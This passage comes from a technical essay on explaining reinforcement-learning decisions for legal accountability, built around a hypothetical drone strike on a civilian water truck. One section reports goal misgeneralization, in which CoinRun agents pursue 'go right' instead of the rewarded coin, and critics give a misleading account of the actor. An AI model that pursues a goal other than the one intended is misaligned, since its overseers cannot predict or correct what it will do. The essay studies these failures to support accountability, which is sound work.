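|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With a single input, the Shapley value is the output minus the average output. For three people, this is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 under both policies. But a fourth person makes policy A less likely to strike and policy B more likely.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients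 along a path from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one.

Suppose that someone has only the attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the network has near the input in question, such as becoming more or less likely to strike as people arrive. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed chances of a correct answer in the two cases, whatever the rest of the network is like. Then

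$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution isn't guaranteed to do better than chance. The proof constructs a network that combines any chosen behaviour near the input with any chosen share. It adjusts the network's outputs for distant inputs, which changes the average. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this construction to work.

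Because the worst case may not occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They asked whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Answers based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guesses. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

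*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that standard attribution can fail even for very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, and that giving the whole group a single share can avoid the failure. In the truck case, "shape and people" would get one share together, which would be accurate but useless to a lawyer who needs to separate the two.

A particular attribution of the strike may still be correct, but a share on its own cannot justify a conclusion such as "the drone would have held its fire if more people had been there". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model many times, which investigators can do if they can replay the network.

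### What an attribution can show about distinction

A share of 0.45 for a launcher-like shape shows at most that the policy responded to an input with that name, which was misleading in the truck case. It does not show that the drone was distinguishing military objectives from civilian objects.

The shares also do not measure how well the inputs distinguish launchers from civilian vehicles. Suppose two drones have identical policies and identical shares for this strike, but the first one's vision software reports a launcher-like shape for one water truck in a thousand and the second one's for one in five. The second drone is far more dangerous to civilians, but only tests on many trucks would reveal the difference. An attribution also cannot give a share to something the drone could not detect, such as a water company's name on the door if the camera could not resolve it.

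The zero attribution for people matters more for proportionality than for distinction. If replays with no people and with twenty people both return 0.70, the presence of civilians had no effect on the policy's output. That would be a serious finding about the weapon's design, and the attribution would have been the reason for running the replays.

Attribution is most useful when it gives investigators something to look into. Greydanus and colleagues saw from saliency maps that their weak Pac-Man agents were not tracking the ghosts, which a player has to avoid. The maps could not show why, but the observation led the researchers to check the reward. They found that the agent received zero reward for being caught, so the score gave it no signal that ghosts were dangerous.

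## What was the policy trained to pursue, and does that explain what it did?

The drone's designers might have given it as little reason to avoid harming civilians as the Pac-Man agents had to avoid ghosts, and a saliency map would not show that. An investigator would have to examine how training rewarded each kind of outcome and how those rewards affected the drone's choice between striking and searching.

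### Splitting the reward

Designers usually build a reward from several terms. The drone might have gained points for destroying a launcher, and lost points for harming civilians and for every second it spent in the air. In 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping these terms apart during training, so that the agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind of reward $c$. The ordinary Q-value is the sum:

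$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here are some invented values for the moment before the strike:

| Kind of reward | Strike | Keep searching | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target destroyed | 6.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Civilian harm | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Time | −0.2 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| Total | 4.8 | 3.1 | +1.7 |

The last column breaks down the 1.7 advantage of striking. The target and the time saved add 2.5, and civilian harm subtracts 0.8.

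With a dozen kinds of reward, such a table becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. If $\Delta_c$ is the difference for reward $c$, and $d$ is the sum of the disadvantages, they want the smallest set $M$ for which

$$\sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d = 0.8$$

Either the 1.5 or the 1.0 would be enough alone. The rule for ties prefers the larger sum, so $M$ contains only "target destroyed". The method then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every advantage in $M$ necessary, which here is civilian harm. In words, the drone struck because the value of the target outweighed the harm to civilians.

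That is accurate, but a court should also know that striking would still have been ahead by 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 if both actions had scored the same for the target. The time saved added more to the score for striking than the additional harm to civilians subtracted. A lawyer should therefore ask for the whole table.

### The price of civilian harm

The civilian row may expose a choice that a person made. Suppose the designers awarded 10 points for a destroyed launcher and deducted 2 for each civilian harmed. Ignoring the discount factor, the −1.0 for striking then corresponds to a prediction of 0.5 civilians harmed on average, and the −0.2 for searching to 0.1. With a penalty of $p$ points per civilian and the same predictions, civilian harm would count $0.4p$ against striking. Searching would have had the higher Q-value if

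$$0.4p > 2.5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 6.25$$

So tripling the penalty to 6 would not have put searching ahead, but quadrupling it to 8 would have. These figures are rough, because a drone trained with a higher penalty would also behave differently later in the mission, which would change the predictions.

Whoever set the penalty at 2 may have made a considered judgment about how much civilian harm a launcher is worth. Or an engineer may have lowered it to 2 because drones trained with a larger penalty never fired. The table doesn't show which happened, but emails and design documents might.

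The −1.0 is also not proof that the drone took account of the people its sensors had detected. In the attribution example, the number of people nearby had no effect on the strike probability. The network could have learned the average harm done by strikes in training and predicted that amount for every strike. An investigator could check by replaying the decision with nobody near the truck. If the value stayed at −1.0, the network predicted the same harm with or without those people.

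### Whether the components are right

The separate Q-values can be wrong even when the agent performs well. An earlier method, HRA, updated each component as if the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that component alone. In the truck case, the target value for "keep searching" would be based on the drone then striking, and the civilian value on it then aborting, so the column would add up values from two futures that cannot both happen.

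Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this fail in a small grid game. An agent trained with HRA stood directly below a treasure and kept pushing against a wall until the game ended, because its Q-values included gold it would supposedly collect later. Their own method finds the next action with the highest total and updates every component as if the agent will take that action. They proved that this leads to the correct components if the Q-values are stored in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, although their network version came very close to the correct values in the same grid.

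They also trained agents to land a simulated rocket, using a reward that included "shaping" terms, extra points that designers add to guide learning. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the shaping terms for speed and distance dominated the agents' choices. If the drone's designers had added points for closing in on suspected launchers, those points could likewise have dominated its decision to strike.

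HRA made an obvious error in the rocket task by producing large positive Q-values for terms that could only ever be penalties. This happened because the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, had let small errors in early training grow. A positive value for civilian harm in the drone's table would be an equally clear sign of a fault.

Investigators can rely on such a table most when the agent picks the action with the highest total, because the numbers then determine the action. Many deep RL systems instead have an actor-critic design. One network, the actor, chooses actions, while another, the critic, predicts rewards and guides the actor's training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows how to split the critic's predictions into components in many such systems. But these systems normally don't use the critic after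 training, and the drone might not even carry it.

### Explaining an action by what would follow

Other methods explain an action by its likely outcomes. Saulières counted 16 works that use the states the action should lead to and 10 that use the expected rewards.

A Q-value combines all of these outcomes into one number, which loses the order of events. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) recovers that order by predicting outcomes over time. In the truck case, the 4.5 for "keep searching" could stand for a second look followed almost at once by a strike on the same truck, or for a long search that ends with a strike on a real launcher somewhere else. The difference matters to the duty of precaution, since a second look would have protected the truck only if it could have changed the decision.

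To get these predictions, investigators could build an approximate model of the agent and generate explanations from it, an approach that *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. They could also run the policy many times in the manufacturer's simulator. But if the simulator contained no water trucks, the predicted outcome of the strike would be a destroyed launcher. Even a correct prediction doesn't show that the policy made it, because the drone's network may not predict outcomes at all.

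### Tracing the strike to training episodes

*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) traces an agent's decisions to the episodes it learned from. The agent is trained with offline RL, so it learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training. The method sorts the recorded episodes into clusters of similar behaviour, such as "falling into the lava" in a grid game. It then retrains the agent once without each cluster and compares the actions the retrained agents choose in the disputed situation. It attributes the decision to the cluster whose removal changes the action most. If several tie, it picks the one whose removal changes the data least.

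Investigators would have to train ten more policies for a drone whose training data formed ten clusters, leaving out a different cluster each time. If the policy trained without "strikes on parked vehicles" kept searching while the other nine struck, they would know to look at the recordings in that cluster.

The strength of this evidence would depend on how often retraining changes the action anyway. In the grid game, removing a cluster changed the action in between 2% and 14% of situations. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the retrained agents disagreed with the original in about 90% of situations, whichever of the eight clusters was missing. With disagreement this common, a changed action in one situation is weak evidence about any particular cluster. Retraining from a different random start, with no cluster removed, would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

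Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the grid game to choose the episode that best explained a move. 70% of the time, they picked the one that the method had identified. The researchers conclude that people get the cause wrong in the other 30%, but this assumes that the method gets it right. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the work and could only partly confirm its main claims. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long episode may contain several behaviours, and trace actions to shorter segments instead.

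The drone probably learned online, by acting in a simulator, which makes tracing harder. A successful strike early in training would change the policy, and the changed policy would approach different vehicles and so generate different episodes. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, sidestep this by examining one round of training at a time. For each record $z_i$ from that round, they compare the direction in which it pushed the network's weights $\theta$ with the direction that would make the action in question more likely:

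$$I_i = \sum_j \bigl\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_j, z_i) \bigr\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the objective that training maximises, and the sum runs over the updates that used the record. The score is positive if the two directions are broadly similar.

Hu and colleagues followed an agent in a driving simulator as it learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the highest-scoring records were ones in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, regardless of traffic. Later, the top records mostly came from when the agent was close behind another car. This helps show how a habit forms. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, so a high score for one episode does not mean that the drone would have held its fire if it had been trained without that episode.

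Two papers from autumn 2026 address parts of this problem. *RL-IF* (2026) estimates how a record affects later rounds of training as well. *D'BEAST* (2026) traces the decisions of driving agents to bad experiences by replaying a fixed training log exactly. It can remove either a whole update or only the penalty in it. With the drone's log, an investigator could remove only the penalties for hitting civilian vehicles and test whether they had affected the 0.70 at all. However, an expert witness would have trouble stating an error rate. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports finding no earlier evaluations of attribution in RL that show how much the results vary between random seeds.

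If the simulator contained no water trucks, these methods could only point to episodes with other vehicles, since no one can remove an episode that never took place. Investigators would have to add water trucks to the simulator and retrain the policy.

### Policies that decide from stored examples

Designers can avoid the need for tracing by making the policy decide from recorded cases. Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a controller that values an action as a weighted average of the outcomes of a few stored cases. A drone of this kind might have based its decision on three earlier strikes that earned 8, 4 and −2 points, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

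$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 4.8$$

An investigator could watch the three recordings. If they all showed launchers in open desert, the drone had relied on cases that were nothing like the truck it struck on a civilian road.

The controller also measures how far a new situation lies from any mixture of the stored cases, and discards the candidate actions with the least support. In a simulated pendulum task, the average score was −1.25 when it discarded half the candidates and −853 when it discarded none. In a test on the records of more than 6,000 hospital patients, a version of the controller predicted clinicians' oxygen therapy decisions about as well as an ordinary neural network did.

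The three cases would be a faithful explanation, because the drone would have computed the 4.8 from them. However, a neural network determines which cases count as similar, and nobody may be able to say why it grouped a water truck with launchers. Sun and colleagues call their controller "accountable" because its decisions have a basis in the data, but this does not make anyone answerable for them.

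### When the policy pursues something else

A policy may not pursue what its training rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward was for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour in training.

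Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. In one maze experiment, an agent earned a reward for reaching a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In another, only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest needed a key. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys even when they had more than they could use.

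If every long vehicle with a hot engine in the drone's simulator was a launcher, then attacking hot vehicles would have earned the same reward as attacking launchers. The policy could then attack any hot vehicle even if the designers' code had no errors. Such a policy would score badly on a road full of civilian trucks, because it would earn penalties there and no points for launchers. A reward that penalizes civilian harm too little is a different fault, because it lets a drone score well even when it harms civilians.

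The CoinRun agents were actor-critics, and their critics were a poor guide to their behaviour. The critic's value estimate was highest when the agent stood at the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on the estimate. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, whereas an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back. An expert who used the critic's values to explain the agent's movements would have told the court that it was heading for the wall.

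The table of Q-values for the truck has the same weakness if it comes from a critic. The critic could subtract 0.8 from the value of striking because of civilian harm, even though the actor had learned to disregard that harm. Investigators would do better to test the policy itself by separating things that always occurred together in training. They could show it launchers with cold engines and buses with hot ones and record which it attacks.

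Such failures are partly preventable. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agents much more likely to pursue it. Adding a few water trucks to the simulator might have had a similar effect, which is relevant to whether the designers took reasonable care.

Training that maximises an average score can still neglect rare cases. Suppose one simulated mission in 1,000 includes a water truck, and striking it loses 10 points. Striking it every time lowers the average by only 0.01 points per mission, so training may never correct the behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best achievable score, so that the full 10 points would count. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it approximately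 minimises the worst shortfall. In its grid-world experiments, existing methods based on minimising the worst shortfall were more robust, although they did not always find the ideal policy.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether developers can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how they trained it. It compares more than 100 training pipelines, testing each agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments. According to the paper, researchers know comparatively little about how successive stages of training combine. A drone might well learn to fly in one stage and to select targets in another.

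### Can a policy have an intention?

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to test after an accident whether an agent acted as if it intended the harm. They compare its policy with the other policies it could have followed. For an event such as a collision, software calculates the probability that it happens under the agent's own policy ($P_\pi$), under the policy most likely to cause it ($P_{\max}$) and under the policy least likely to cause it ($P_{\min}$). The intention-quotient is

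$$\rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

The quotient is 1 for an agent that did everything possible to bring about the event and 0 for one that did everything possible to avoid it. Its denominator, the scope of agency, measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. If the scope is close to zero, the quotient is weak evidence, because even the most careful driver would have hit the pedestrian about as often as the agent.

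Their test case is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. Over the moments before the collision, the quotient averaged 0.73 but the scope of agency only 0.18, well below the 0.5 they required. They therefore generated variations with different road conditions, more or less cautious pedestrians, and sometimes no truck. Across 21 versions, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope of agency to 0.50. Because 0.84 exceeded their threshold of 0.75, they concluded that there was evidence the car intended to hit the pedestrian. A second car scored 0.53 after 100 versions, which was inconclusive, and a third scored 0.14, evidence that it had no such intention. These verdicts depend on the thresholds. If the researchers had required 0.9, the result for the first car would have been inconclusive too.

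The same calculation for the drone needs a few more invented numbers. A strike destroys the truck with probability 0.9, and no policy can do better. Aborting leaves it unharmed, and if the drone keeps searching, it later destroys the truck with probability 0.48. Then

$$P_\pi = 0.70 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.48 = 0.75, \qquad \rho = \frac{0.75 - 0}{0.9 - 0} \approx 0.83$$

By the thresholds for the car, this is evidence that the drone intended to destroy a civilian water truck. But the calculation would be the same if the drone had intended to destroy a launcher and mistaken the truck for one. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no access to an agent's beliefs, which is one reason they claim only "incomplete evidence" of intention. Variations could help distinguish the two cases. If the quotient fell sharply when the truck was easy to recognise, that would suggest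 the drone had misidentified it.

The method also has trouble distinguishing an aim from a side effect. If striking the truck was the most likely way to kill the people beside it, the drone would get a high quotient for killing them as well, even if it would never have fired at people with no truck nearby.

The method would also be hard to apply in practice. It needs an accurate model of everything relevant in the environment, and even the simplified road scene had about 120,000 states. Someone would also have to translate the drone's neural network into a policy within that model.

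None of this would establish the mental element of a crime, which a prosecutor has to prove about a human defendant. Two crews could launch identical drones, each with a quotient of 0.83, where the first crew has read in a test report that the drone attacks civilian water trucks and hopes that it will, and the second does not know that it does. One could not tell the crews apart by the quotient, and a low quotient would not clear the first crew.

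Cano Córdoba and colleagues use "intention" to mean only the state of the world that an agent plans towards. They suggest that manufacturers should face a higher standard of accountability if their agents harm people intentionally than if the harm is negligent or accidental. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that restates the method, presents it as one part of an accountability process. A legislature could adopt this higher standard for product liability without asking what anyone at the company intended. In a criminal trial, the intention quotient would have the same role as a test report.

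## Would the strike have happened if something had been different?

Courts often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the conduct in dispute. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where a claimant has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury. In the truck case, a claimant might argue that the army should have launched the drone an hour later. By then the parked truck's engine would have been cold, and the drone might not have struck.

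"If the truck's engine had been cold, the drone would have kept searching" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Investigators can check this by replaying the decision with a lower heat reading. "The truck would have survived" is harder to check because it also depends on what would have happened on the road.

### Pictures of what would have changed the decision

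A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have led the policy to a different action. Changing the heat reading is easy if heat is a named input, but if the network works directly from camera pixels, someone has to produce a picture of the same scene with something different in it. In 2022, Gajcin and Dusparic found few methods for producing counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning, and Saulières still describes them as under-represented.

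Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, built one for agents that play Atari games. The agent's network turns each game image into 256 numbers and then turns those into action probabilities. Software compresses the 256 numbers into a list $z_0$ and looks for a nearby list $z$ that would make some other action $a'$ likely, by minimising

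$$\lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(a' \mid z)\bigr)$$

The squared distance keeps $z$ close to the original, and the logarithm falls as $a'$ becomes more likely.

Another network, the generator, then draws the picture. It has learned to reconstruct game images from the agent's action probabilities and a 16-number summary of the scene. Training removes anything from the summary that would reveal the agent's choice, so the generator must get that information from the probabilities. Given the old summary and the new probabilities, it draws the old scene, changed to match what usually accompanies the new action. In one Space Invaders example, the new picture lacks an enemy, and the agent would move right instead of moving left and shooting.

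The generator can also produce scenes that could never occur. In Seaquest, where the player steers one submarine, it once drew two, although no training image contained more than one. For the drone, it might draw a vehicle with half a launch tube, and a court would learn little from the policy's response to such an image.

A realistic picture could mislead a court more easily. Suppose, as in the attribution example, that every launcher in training had a crew beside it. If a generator is asked for a scene in which the drone keeps searching, it might remove the people along with the launch tube, because people and strikes went together in training. The picture would suggest that the people had contributed to the strike even if the policy ignored them. The policy also might not choose to keep searching when given the finished picture, because the method adjusts numbers inside the network, not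 pixels. Investigators should therefore run the policy on the picture and then undo the changes one at a time.

Olson and colleagues tested whether such pictures help people who aren't machine-learning experts. Thirty people watched videos of two Space Invaders agents, one of which could not detect its own ship's position. From the videos, 57% correctly picked the flawed agent, but nobody could say what was wrong with it. After seeing the generated pictures, 90% picked the right agent and 60% named the flaw. Another 30 people were instead shown the most similar real game images in which the agent had acted differently. The share who picked the flawed agent fell from 63% to 47%, which could be due to chance. Real images never show impossible scenes, but even among 25 million of them, the closest match often differed from the original in many ways.

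### Questions with proven answers

A picture or a replay covers only one altered scene. A lawyer may want to know whether the drone would have fired at every engine temperature between 20 and 90 °C, and no number of replays can strictly prove that. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called soid that can prove such answers for some decision programs.

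It first runs the program with a symbol, such as $h$ for heat, in place of a number. Whenever the program branches, soid records the condition that leads down each path, such as $h > 60$. A solver, which is software that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together, then answers one of two kinds of question about a range of situations $X$:

$$\text{might: } \exists x \in X,\ A(x) = \text{strike} \qquad\qquad \text{would: } \forall x \in X,\ A(x) = \text{strike}$$

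Here $A(x)$ is the program's action in situation $x$, and $X$ excludes the situation that actually occurred. The investigator gets an example if the answer to a "might" question is yes, and a counterexample if the answer to a "would" question is no, such as a temperature at which the drone would not have fired.

Judson and colleagues tested soid on a simulated crash. A self-driving car entered a junction without the right of way while another car was signalling a right turn. The other car went straight on, and they collided. The researchers trained three versions of the car by Q-learning. They penalised the standard car heavily for crashes, rewarded the impatient one only for speed, and rewarded the pathological one for crashing. All three would have driven into the junction in the situation that led to the crash, so the crash alone could not reveal which was which. Two further questions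 could:

| Car | Might it have waited if the other car had signalled differently? | Might it have waited if the other car's position had also been different? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

Questions about the signal alone took about eight seconds each to answer. Questions that also covered a range of positions took two to five minutes, because the program could then follow 19 paths instead of three.

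The tool examines the whole program, not only the learned part. In a second test, a decision tree rated people's health risk from their body mass index. The tree was correct, but the code that calculated the index was written for metric units and received pounds and inches, so the index was wrong. An analysis of the tree alone would have missed the error. A drone could have a similar fault if its sensor reported Fahrenheit to a policy trained on Celsius. A truck at 25 °C would register as 77, so parked vehicles on a warm day would appear to have hot engines.

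The method could not yet handle the drone's policy in 2023. It assumed a program that always does the same thing in the same situation, and Judson and colleagues listed support for deep neural networks as future work. They also assumed that the log and the code came from the actual event. *soid*, a later paper by Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, presents the tool as an aid to legal accountability and relies on the same kind of solver. Because soid analyses only the program, it can prove what a car would have decided but not whether the cars would still have collided.

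### When the policy chooses at random

Suppose investigators replay the truck decision with a cold engine and everything else unchanged:

| Engine | Strike | Search | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, as it was | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Cold, an hour later | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If the software always takes the most likely action, the drone would have kept searching, and the delay would have prevented the strike at that step.

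If the software chooses at random, a cold engine might lower the chance of a strike from 70% to 40%. But the claimant is asking about a drone that did strike. The strike is evidence about the random draw, so a good answer has to take it into account.

An investigator can answer a counterfactual question with a structural causal model, which treats every random event as a fixed function of its causes and some noise. The drone's action is then $a = f(o, u)$, where $o$ is the observation and $u$ is the noise. The investigator works out which values of $u$ are compatible with what happened, changes $o$, and computes the action again with those values of $u$.

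Suppose the software again strikes if a random draw between 0 and 1 is below 0.70. If the engine had been cold, it would have struck below 0.40, searched between 0.40 and 0.90, and aborted above that. If investigators can recover the draw from the log or the seed, they can tell exactly what the software would have chosen at that step. With a draw of 0.31, the drone would still have struck, but with a draw of 0.55, it would have searched.

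If nobody recorded the draw or knows how the software used it, investigators have to assume something about $f$. Oberst and Sontag propose the Gumbel-max model. It gives each action its own noise value, $g = -\log(-\log u)$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It adds this to the logarithm of the action's probability and picks the action with the highest total:

$$a = \arg\max_j \bigl\{ \log p_j + g_j \bigr\}$$

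This produces each action exactly as often as its probability requires. Here is one set of noise values applied to both engines:

| | Strike | Search | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Total with a hot engine | −0.36 + 0.50 = **0.14** | −1.39 + 0.40 = −0.99 | −3.00 + 1.00 = −2.00 |
| Total with a cold engine | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | −0.69 + 0.40 = **−0.29** | −2.30 + 1.00 = −1.30 |

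With this noise, the drone strikes if the engine is hot and searches if it is cold. An investigator would generate many such sets of noise values, keep those for which the drone strikes when the engine is hot, and calculate the proportion of these for which it also strikes when the engine is cold. The proportion is 4/7, or about 57%.

This result follows from a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Let $p$ be the original probabilities and $p'$ the changed ones. If outcome $i$ happened, outcome $j$ could not have happened instead when

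$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

A change can turn one outcome into another only if it makes the second more likely relative to the first. A cold engine doubles the probabilities of searching and aborting and lowers that of striking, so noise that led to searching or aborting with a hot engine cannot lead to a strike with a cold one. All the strikes with a cold engine, 0.40 of the total, must therefore come from the 0.70 that were strikes with a hot engine. So the probability that the strike would still have happened with a cold engine is 0.40/0.70 = 4/7.

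Ordinary software can violate stability, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose the drone's software sorts the actions from most to least likely before it draws a number. With a cold engine, searching comes first, so draws below 0.50 lead to a search and draws from 0.50 to 0.90 lead to a strike. A draw of 0.80 would make the drone search if the engine was hot and strike if it was cold. Draws below 0.70 lead to a strike with a hot engine, but only those between 0.50 and 0.70 would still lead to one with a cold engine. The chance that the drone would have struck anyway falls to 2/7, or about 29%.

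An army could test both versions of the software a million times without telling them apart, because both strike 70% of the time with a hot engine and 40% of the time with a cold one. Those two figures are compatible with any answer in the range

$$\frac{0.70 + 0.40 - 1}{0.70} \approx 14\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{0.40}{0.70} \approx 57\%$$

The chance that the delay would have prevented the strike is therefore between 43% and 86%. Claimants in civil cases often have to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. The claim would fail if an expert used Gumbel-max and testified to 43%, but it could succeed if the expert knew that the software sorted the actions and testified to 71%. Gumbel-max gives the figure least favourable to the claimant, and a court might never learn that using it was an assumption. In a criminal trial, even 86% would leave reasonable doubt.

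Investigators can avoid this doubt by reading the code that turns noise into an action. They should also check whether an hour's delay would have changed the random number. If the generator takes its seed from the clock, a later launch would have produced a new number, and investigators could infer nothing about it from the original strike. The chance of a strike would then have been 40%, so the delay would have had a 60% chance of preventing it.

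### What would have happened next

If the drone had kept searching, it would have chosen again a fraction of a second later and might have struck the truck then. To say whether the truck would have survived, investigators need a model of everything that would have followed.

Oberst and Sontag developed their method to answer such questions in medicine. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a new treatment policy on the records. They deliberately left the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status out of the data, so the new policy was worse than the doctors' policy that had produced the records. Standard estimation methods still rated it as better, and so did the counterfactual method. In about 10% of all cases, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy.

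The method was still useful because it identified particular patients whose records a doctor could check. For one of them, the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it did not include glucose levels. Similarly, a model of the road that left out a second drone in the area might wrongly predict that the truck would have survived.

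Researchers have since tried to replace single answers with ranges. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the exact range over every causal model that fits the data is often very wide, sometimes from 0 to 1. The uncertainty also grows over several steps. If the truck's survival depended on three further events, each with a chance of between 50% and 90% given the ones before, the chance of all three would be between 13% and 73%. The paper therefore adds two assumptions to narrow the ranges.

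*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for probabilities known only as ranges. That would suit the truck case, because investigators could only estimate how often a parked truck drives away within the hour, even though a replay gives the policy's 0.40 exactly.

A narrower range is not necessarily better evidence. In the truck case, the range is 14% to 57%. Assuming counterfactual stability narrows it to a single figure, 57%, without adding any facts about the drone.

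### When another weapon would have struck anyway

The "but for" test gives strange results when several causes would each have been enough. Suppose two drones fire at the water truck at the same moment, and either missile alone would have destroyed it. The truck would still have been destroyed if only one drone had fired, so neither shot passes the test on its own. The usual fix is to treat the two shots together as the cause, since the truck would not have been destroyed if neither drone had fired.

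Suppose that only drone A fires. Drone B is about to fire too, but it detects the explosion and holds its fire. If A had not fired, B would have destroyed the truck, so A's shot again fails the test. In a similar example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed definitions of an "actual cause" to deal with such cases. In the most recent version, an investigator may keep other actions as they happened while removing the one in question. B did not fire, so if the investigator keeps that fact and removes A's shot, the truck survives. A's shot was therefore an actual cause.

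According to *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022), Halpern also used this idea to define an explanation as a fact that someone does not know for certain and that would be an actual cause if it were true. What counts as an explanation therefore depends on what the person asking already knows. An engineer who knows that the policy attacks hot vehicles needs to be told that the truck's engine was hot, while the driver's family, who knew that, need to be told about the policy.

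*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that Halpern and Pearl's definition can go wrong when one agent reacts to another. In its example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water, and an assassin notices and poisons the wine. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice of glass as a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But if the antidote had been in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water and the victim would still have died.

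By the same reasoning, we could blame a driver for dying in a drone strike. Suppose a driver can take the left or the right road, and the drone strikes whichever road the driver takes. The driver goes left and dies. If we hold the strike on the left road fixed, the driver would have survived by going right, so the driver's turn counts as a cause of the death under the definition.

Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this result by looking for the smallest set of actions that would have to change. Changing the drone's strike alone would have saved the driver, so the driver's turn is not in the set. They also count an action as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined scenario when it acted. Drone B did not fire because it had detected an explosion. Without A's shot there would have been no explosion, so B's decision not to fire is a background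 condition rather than part of the cause.

### Dividing responsibility in a swarm

If several drones contributed to a strike, investigators may want to know how much each one contributed. A formula by Hana Chockler and Halpern gives an agent the share

$$\frac{m}{|A| + |W|}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions in the cause, $m$ is how many of them were the agent's, and $|W|$ is the number of background actions that the investigator has to hold fixed. An agent involved in several causes gets the highest of its fractions. When both drones fire at once, each gets 1/2. When A fires and B holds back, A's share is also 1/2, because the investigator has to hold B's restraint fixed, and B's is 0. As this example shows, the shares need not add up to 1.

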